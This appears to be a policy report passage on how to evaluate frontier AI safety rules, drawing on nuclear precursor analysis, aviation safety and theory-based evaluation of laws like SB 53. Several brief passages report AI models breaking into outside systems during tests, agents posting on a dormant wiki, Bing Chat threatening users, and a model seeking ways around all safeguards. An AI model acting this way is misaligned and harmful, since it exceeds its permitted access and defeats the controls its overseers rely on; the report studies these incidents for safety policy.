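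Counting releases instead of developers makes the AI figure larger. The 375 releases in GovAI's study of four developers over eight years average about 47 a year. But a release is more like a new aircraft design than a flight, because millions of people use the same model. Counting every conversation would give AI more exposure than aviation, but the conversations are not independent trials, since a fault in the model affects all of them.

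### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

A nuclear accident usually takes several failures in a row. An accident sequence is a chain of failures that ends in damage to the reactor core, and a precursor is an event that completes part of the chain. In 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to score precursors a few months later, in the summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

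The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A plant's operator sends the NRC a standard report of an event, such as an unplanned shutdown or a failed safety system.
2. The Idaho National Laboratory checks the report against fixed criteria, which rule out about 85% of reports.
3. An analyst looks at the rest and often needs only a rough worst-case calculation to dismiss an event.
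4. If the event still looks serious, the analyst changes the NRC's risk model of that plant to match what happened and recalculates the probability of core damage.
5. A second analyst and a manager review the result. If it is above the threshold, the operator has 30 days to comment.

The risk model is a tree. It starts with an event such as a power cut and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the paths that end in core damage gives:

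P(core damage | event) = sum of the probabilities of all damaging paths

Equipment that failed during the event gets a failure probability of 1. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failing, because it could have failed that day.

The calculation is different for a fault that did not shut down the reactor. Suppose a broken pump raises the yearly probability of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and the plant repairs it after three months. The added risk is 4 in 100,000 a year for a quarter of a year, a total of 1 in 100,000.

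An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, although the threshold for shutdowns is higher at some plants. A score of one in a thousand makes it a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a storm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied the safety systems. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, so operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged.

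The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 1, treated the clogged strainer as failed, and assumed that nobody could have restored outside power within 12 hours. It still gave the generators their usual chance of failing, even though they had run throughout.

The resulting probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range of 1 to 20 in 10,000. The most likely path to damage, which accounted for about 35% of that probability, began with both generators failing. Two high-pressure cooling systems would then also have had to fail, with no power restored within half an hour.

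The analysts also ran the model without FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The probability rose to 78 in 10,000, so:

effect of FLEX = 8 − 78 = −70 in 10,000

A model can estimate how much a safety measure reduced the risk of a catastrophe at one plant on one day. The estimate needs no control group because the model also calculates what the risk would have been without the measure.

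The estimate depends on uncertain inputs to the model. The NRC had little data on how reliable the portable equipment was, and it used placeholder values for human error. Making those errors five times as likely raised the score to 19 in 10,000, which would still be a reduction of about three-quarters. The effect of the equipment may also differ from the effect of the rule that required it. The industry had proposed FLEX before the NRC ordered plants to adopt such measures in 2012, so some plants might have bought the equipment anyway.

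The NRC then looked for the same weakness at other plants. Its *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes how staff modeled a similar storm at eight plants with different designs. The agency sent the lessons to other operators in an information notice, *IN 2021-03* (2021).

### What the scores show about the regime

The NRC selected 24 of the 165 event reports from 2024 for analysis and found nine precursors, plus a tenth from an inspection, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. No category showed a statistically significant increase, which the NRC takes as a sign that its oversight remains effective.

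The data don't fully support that conclusion. The trend could also have been flat if oversight had no effect, or if better oversight had offset the ageing of the plants. Two rare events among the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look, since eight of the ten in 2024 came from inspection findings.

The longer record is more persuasive. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors from 1977 to 1979 (excluding the Three Mile Island accident itself), 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, in 2002. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that after Three Mile Island the NRC inspected plants more and demanded more detailed event reports. Both changes should have raised the count, so the fall probably reflects a real improvement. The list doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the NRC's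 rules, the industry's own efforts or experience.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Critics of risk models point out that the models did not prevent either of two similar nuclear accidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island, and operators misread what was happening until the core had begun to melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published a large study of reactor risks in 1975, but it had no system for using such a model to analyze events like the one at Davis-Besse.

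Defenders reply that this was a reason to start the precursor programme. A review committee had already recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors, and the programme later gave the Davis-Besse event a score of one in a thousand. But the NRC lists eight significant precursors for 1977, and four of them scored higher. The programme would therefore have put the event on a short list, but not at the top.

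The criticism is stronger for Fukushima, where a tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once. The physicist M. V. Ramana argued afterwards that risk models give false confidence because they handle such common causes of failure badly. Leaving a hazard out of a model amounts to setting its risk to zero. The NRC's own models long focused on failures inside the plant. They did not all include earthquakes until December 2017 or high winds until 2020, and most still leave out internal fires or floods.

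Earlier warnings included a 1999 flood that disabled safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France. A precursor programme could have helped regulators learn from that flood, but only if its models covered flooding and regulators shared information across borders.

The accident record gives a rough check on the models. The 1975 study put the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By March 2011 the world had about 14,500 reactor-years of experience, so at that rate about 0.7 accidents would be expected. There had been three, including Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one, and the chance of at least three was about 4%. Chernobyl's reactor was very different in design from the American ones in the study. Without it there were two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about 16%. The study's estimate was probably too low, but decades of worldwide operation were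 not enough to prove it.

### Inspections, ownership and peer review

Inspection records, like incident counts, contain only what someone notices. In "The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants" (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used differences between inspectors to estimate violations and their detection separately. Suppose two inspectors visit the same plants at about the same time, and one reports violations on 40% of visits and the other on 20%. The difference can't come from the plants, so the second inspector is probably missing at least half of the violations. Feinstein found that inspectors differed considerably, so a clean record depended partly on who had visited. Illinois could use this method on its audits of frontier developers only if several auditors examined the same companies.

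A larger natural experiment began around 2000, when price-regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of American reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare these reactors with the rest, on the assumption that the timing of the transfers was unrelated to safety. An earlier version in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) gives these estimates:

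| Outcome | Change after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

A likely reason is that shutdowns cost the new owners revenue, so maintenance that kept a reactor running also paid for itself. The estimates for unsafe events were imprecise, but some became larger and statistically significant after Hausman accounted for the extra electricity these reactors generated.

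Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such research. The effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Economists therefore still disagree about the effects of deregulation, despite having two decades of data on about 50 affected reactors and another 50 as controls. A similar study of twelve AI developers would be far less likely to produce a conclusive answer.

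*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a more recent evaluation of the nuclear regime, finds that reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to review went on to have 0.4% fewer reportable safety events. The result holds under many statistical controls, but regulators did not set review lengths at random. The true benefit of longer reviews could be larger if regulators spent more time on the more worrying plants, or smaller if they spent more time on newer and better designs.

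The industry also polices itself. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this worked because another accident anywhere could have closed every plant. The institute rated the plants and presented the results to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed poor performers in front of their peers. Rees adds that the institute needed the NRC behind it, since some companies responded only when the regulator might step in.

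His account explains how peer pressure could change conduct, but it can't separate the institute's effect from that of the NRC's tougher regulation in the same years. The inspection reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't easily check them. A catastrophe at one frontier developer could likewise bring severe restrictions on all of them. But frontier developers compete far more directly than the regional utilities of 1979 did, and under a similar system each would have to show its weaknesses to rivals.

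### Airline finances and near misses

Aviation has enough accidents for some statistical work. In "Profitability and Product Quality" (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This is consistent with airlines cutting back on safety when profits are low, though weak management could cause both low profits and accidents.

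Hausman points out that airline passengers can avoid a carrier they distrust, whereas electricity users cannot tell which plant their power came from. Catastrophic AI risk is closer to nuclear power in this respect, because customers can judge whether a model writes good code but not whether its developer could stop it from escaping a test.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but companies don't always learn from them. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in "Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses" (2016). Airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. The incident in which OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki looks like a near miss without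 clear signs of danger. A duty to report such events may therefore achieve little unless someone works out what harm they could have caused.

Some near misses come to light only if the people involved feel safe reporting them. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had not shared the warning with others. The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

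The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. They are still useful for finding hazards that nobody was looking for. Frontier AI laws protect some whistleblowers from retaliation, but they don't give a developer's engineers a neutral office where they can routinely report their own mistakes.

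### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. At the airline industry's 2024 rate of one fatal accident per 5.8 million flights, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in that many flights would have been about 0.3%. The large number of airline flights made it possible to recognise a dangerous design after only two accidents.

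The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had a near miss with the same fault. Its crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved part of the tail, but their report left out important details, and the airline returned the aircraft to service.

The case matters for AI because of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer do some certification work on its behalf. International experts who reviewed the process in 2019 concluded that the FAA had known too little about how MCAS worked. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some of the employees acting for the FAA had known of problems but not reported them.

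These inquiries are strong evidence that delegation helped the fault get through certification. They don't show that delegation makes aircraft less safe on average, because the FAA had relied on it for decades while accident rates fell. A regulator without enough engineers might also miss faults that a manufacturer's own staff would catch.

A regulator can be well warned of a danger and still make a poor decision. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

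### What frontier AI lacks

Nuclear analysts can reuse old data because reactors change slowly. When the NRC analyzed the 2020 storm, it used a study published in 1990 for the probability that a relief valve would stick open. Data on how often a 2023 language model misbehaved would be little help in estimating how often a 2026 model will. Some safeguards around a model, such as network isolation, access controls and the procedure for stopping a test, change more slowly. Developers could start by collecting failure rates for those.

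Even with such rates, no accepted model connects them to a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Failures with a common cause may be the hardest part. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if whatever defeats one always defeats the others. For the Iowa storm, the NRC could assume that about 13% of clogging events would block both strainers. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safeguards, and a capable model, unlike debris, might look for a way around all of them.

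Standard reports would be much easier to introduce. The NRC receives them even when nobody has been hurt, and it publishes its detailed analyses. An AI report could list which safeguards were in place, which failed and what stopped the incident. California requires only a few basic facts, which would not be enough for such an analysis.

Independence depends partly on who controls the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate crashes without defending its own rules, because the FAA writes the rules. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners insisted that the analysis of operating events stay independent of the staff who license plants. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. California's attorney general can demand documents, but he is looking for violations of the law, which gives a company reason to guard what it says.

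Frontier AI also has few similar units, although its developers may have more in common than one would expect from such a small group. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. A regulator could follow the NRC's response to the Iowa storm and ask every large developer to work out what would have happened if the Hugging Face breach had begun in its own test environment. The answers could show which developers relied on a single safeguard, though they would not provide a reliable probability.

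## Judging a rule by its mechanism

When nobody can measure how much a rule lowers catastrophic risk, evaluators can still examine how it would do so. A disclosure law, for example, lowers risk only if someone reads what a developer discloses, spots a problem and gets the developer to fix it. Evaluators can list these steps and look for evidence on each one. They can then judge whether the rule could work and where it is likely to fail, but not how large its effect is.

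### Theory-based evaluation

The method comes from research on social programmes. Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), calls it theory-based evaluation and illustrates it with job training for disadvantaged young people. Such a programme assumes that they are out of work because they lack skills and good work habits. To succeed, it needs them to hear about the training, sign up, attend, learn something, look for work, find an employer who is hiring, and keep the job. Weiss lists 15 such steps, and many of them often fail. Even the best programmes, she writes, raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10%.

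Organisers who know which step of a programme failed know what to change. The textbook *Purposeful Program Theory* gives the example of a programme that hands out apples to improve people's health. If the apples never arrived, the delivery failed. If they arrived but nobody ate them, the organisers were wrong about how to change people's behaviour.

*Theory-Based Evaluation*, a review of ten years of the approach, points out that a list of activities is not enough. "Developers publish frameworks and the attorney general enforces them" describes what happens under SB 53, but not why a developer would become more careful. The evaluators Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley made such reasons central to their "realist evaluation". Their classic example is security cameras in car parks, which might reduce theft by helping the police catch thieves or by scaring thieves away. Arrests should rise at first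 if the cameras work by catching thieves, whereas thefts could fall without any arrests if they work by deterrence.

The same measure can also work in one context and fail in another. TASO's *Realist evaluation* quotes Pawson and Tilley's principle that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". For instance, the threat of bad publicity might influence a developer that sells to cautious banks but not one whose customers don't care about its reputation.

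John Mayne's guide for an agricultural research initiative, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), turns the approach into a procedure. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result if four conditions hold:

1. The theory behind the programme is plausible, and at least some of the key people involved agree with it.
2. The programme carried out its planned activities.
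3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged their share.

The evaluator has to look further along the chain when earlier research has established less. An evaluator of a vaccination programme may only need to confirm that people received the vaccine, because previous programmes have shown that it works. There is no comparable research on frontier AI safety frameworks, so an evaluator has to check more than whether a developer published one.

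Plausible theories also tend to contain mistakes. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six such evaluations and found that the original theory was not completely right in any of them. The evaluations did identify unnecessary parts of programmes and raise new questions.

### Can a mechanism replace a measured effect?

Philosophers disagree about how much such a chain can prove. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that health researchers support causal claims with both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022) discusses extending this idea beyond medicine. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, considers the thesis ambiguous, partly because it leaves open how much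 evidence of a mechanism researchers need. She supports two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones. Other philosophers think either kind of evidence can be enough by itself.

Sceptics of reasoning from mechanisms point to treatments that made sense but did harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a doctor who checked only the heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working.

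A measured effect in one place is evidence about another only if the same mechanism can operate there. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give an example in their 2012 book "Evidence-Based Policy". A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition, and their children became better nourished. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved much less. One likely reason is that mothers there often did not control the family's food, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what.

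Examining a frontier rule's mechanism is more useful for finding failure than for proving success. If a rule can work in only one way and one link in that causal chain is broken, the rule has no effect. Even if every link but the last holds, the rule may do nothing or, like the heart drugs, do harm.

### From a published framework to lower risk

The most obvious way SB 53's framework duty could lower risk is through outside readers. In the table, "untested" means only that the public evidence doesn't yet point either way. Officials and companies may know more.

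| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The law leads a developer to publish something it otherwise would not have | Anthropic and xAI issued new documents days before the law took effect, but the major developers already had frameworks | Supported for some wording, untested for the rest |
| Capable outsiders read it | Researchers score frameworks in detail, and the Midas Project checked OpenAI's within days of a release | Supported |
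| Readers can tell whether the developer broke a promise | OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework required, and OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous | Contradicted in that case |
| Someone can penalise a breach | The attorney general can sue, but there is no public record of a penalty | Untested |
| The penalty is large enough to matter | The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, though lost customers or staff could cost more | Untested |
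| The developer improves its conduct instead of loosening its promises | Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it promised less frequent reviews, and no developer has published a record of improving its tests because of SB 53 | Contradicted for one promise, untested for conduct |
| The new conduct lowers catastrophic risk | Nobody has an accepted way to calculate this | Untested |

The chain has seven links. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 21% chance of holding (0.8⁷). So a law can look reasonable at every step and still probably fail.

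The third link is the best place to improve the law, because the later links depend on it. An outsider could check a promise to "give outside experts 20 working days with each new model", but not a promise to "involve experts where appropriate". Readers also have to notice when a promise changes, which is hard because developers often revise their frameworks without saying so. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to identify a technology's harms. But they add that transparency is "often insufficient" unless someone can verify what companies disclose.

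The law also has to keep covering the right developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in four years. It would fall below the law's threshold while being just as capable. Under the law, the California Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

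#### A second route, through the courts

A framework could also lower risk even if no reader catches a breach in time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to document risks makes that advice harder to follow. If courts can then compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals, the developer has a reason to be careful before anyone sues.

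California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test this route if the court uses the company's published promises to judge its conduct. But the route can fail, because a cautious lawyer could keep a danger out of the company's records by discouraging the assessment that would reveal it.

If the courts offered a second, independent 21% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works would be 1 − 0.79², or 38%. The two routes are unlikely to be fully independent, because vague promises would weaken both.

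The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use depend on the state as their only reader. Reason Foundation fears that they will become a formality, since developers must file them even when nothing has changed. A simple check would be whether officials ever follow up with a developer about a summary, and whether the developer changes anything in response.

### Testing before release and independent audits

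Testing before release and independent audits can work through similar chains, but the evidence for testing is much stronger:

| Link | Testing before release | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets enough access | Supported while developers cooperate; contradicted in September 2026, when Britain's AISI missed several new models | Untested for AI; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
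| The outsider finds a real problem | Supported by AISI's reports to OpenAI | Supported for pollution in Gujarat, untested for AI |
| The developer fixes it | Supported by OpenAI's repairs | Supported for pollution in Gujarat, untested for AI |
| The fix lowers catastrophic risk | Untested; AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested | Untested |

Testing models before release protects people only from those a company releases. The Hugging Face breach came mainly from an internal model during a test, so a rule that requires more testing without requiring secure test environments could create new risks.

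By Cartwright and Hardie's reasoning, the Gujarat results are evidence about AI only if the audits work the same way. Gujarat's auditors checked pollution against a legal limit, but the Illinois auditors will check a developer against its own promises, so a developer with weak promises could pass easily. The audit would constrain developers more if the law also required some minimum promises.

### How a safety rule can reduce safety

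A mechanism can also show how a rule might do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model two companies. The first builds a general-purpose model, and the second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Regulators start by setting a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the first chooses how safe to make its model, and the second can then make it safer.

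In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product. Let x be the safety of the general developer's model and y the safety of the finished product. If the companies split revenue equally, their profits are:

general developer: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which grow faster and faster as a company does more. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. The table shows what happens under two kinds of rule, with the split fixed at half:

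| Rule | General developer's model | Final product | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In the second row, the general developer stops spending on safety because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the safety work and complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule. A minimum just above 0.375 would do the most damage, lowering safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum of this kind backfires.

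Regulating both companies doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. The rule works because it binds both of them, which an informal promise would not do. If the general developer voluntarily raised its model to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the general developer would end up worse off than at the start.

The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions that everyone obeys the rules, safer products always earn more, and the specialist can make up for any safety work that the general developer skips. The last assumption is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because a hospital software company can't do much about an AI model's ability to help build a weapon. The model is also not evidence that rules have backfired anywhere.

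SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's frontier duties apply to the companies that train the models, so the backfiring result does not apply to them. It is relevant to governments that would regulate only the businesses using AI. Those governments should check whether developers of general-purpose models cut their own safety work after such a rule takes effect.

### How much evidence a new duty needs

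If the effects of frontier rules on catastrophes can't be measured, lawmakers have to decide how much evidence is enough. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The venture capitalist Martin Casado argued that governments should make new AI rules only once they understand the technology's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in a 2024 article, calling for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies.

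Casper and colleagues think such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies control much of what outsiders know. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

Their answer depends on the type of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, while a process rule governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

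Bommasani and colleagues come close to this view in their 2025 report for California. They count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive harm. Like Casado, they also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk. SB 53 appeals to people on both sides. Reason Foundation, for example, praises it for responding to "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The sides are more likely to disagree about stricter duties, such as audits.

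Most of this argument concerns whether AI is dangerous, but a rule can fail to reduce a real danger. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI to society. That cost should instead be compared with how much the paperwork reduces those risks, and that reduction could also be negligible. Their argument for process rules is strongest where someone will use the information, but SB 53 keeps much of it confidential.

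Showing that a rule had halved the rate of catastrophes could take centuries, so demanding such proof before imposing any new duty amounts to deciding against regulation. People who want proof of benefit could instead ask for evidence on the steps by which the rule is supposed to work, such as a trial in which auditors found that a developer had broken its promises and the developer then corrected the breaches.

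### What a wrong decision costs

The right standard of proof depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A rule costs the industry $100 million a year and, if it works, cuts the chance to 0.8%. It would then save 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million a year. If q is the probability that the rule works, adopting it is worthwhile when:

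q × $200 million > $100 million

The rule therefore needs more than a 50% chance of working. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 5% chance is enough. If a catastrophe would cost only $10 billion, the rule isn't worth adopting even if it is certain to work.

A rule that might cause harm needs a higher chance of working to justify its cost. Suppose the rule has a 60% chance of saving $200 million and a 20% chance of causing a loss of the same size. The expected saving is (0.6 − 0.2) × $200 million, or $80 million, which is less than the cost.

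A rule that lawmakers can reverse needs less evidence. Take the original rule, and suppose it has a 30% chance of working and would otherwise do nothing. Keeping it for ten years regardless would lose an average of $40 million a year, or $400 million in total. Now suppose lawmakers learn after one year whether it works, and repeal it if it doesn't. They lose an average of $40 million in the first year, but have a 30% chance of gaining $100 million in each of the next nine:

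−40 + 0.3 × 9 × 100 = $230 million

With this option, the rule is worth trying if its chance of working is above about 9%, instead of 50%.

The calculation assumes that a year is long enough to find out whether the rule works and that lawmakers would then act. A year without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence, so lawmakers would have to examine the links in the rule's mechanism. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would make repeal more likely. Critics may still worry that disclosure duties will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of collecting it.

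Waiting too long to restrict a model can be harder to undo than restricting it unnecessarily. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, but a government can lift a temporary restriction on publishing them. Such a restriction also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical research, but these are usually easier to limit.

Governments have acted on this kind of reasoning before they had proof of the final effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of inaction on climate change at 5% of economic output a year, possibly as much as 20%, and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. If cutting emissions would avoid the whole 5% loss, it would be worthwhile even if the forecast had only a one-in-four chance of being right. Frontier AI has no comparable estimate of either cost, so people who agree about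 the mechanism can still disagree about the rule.
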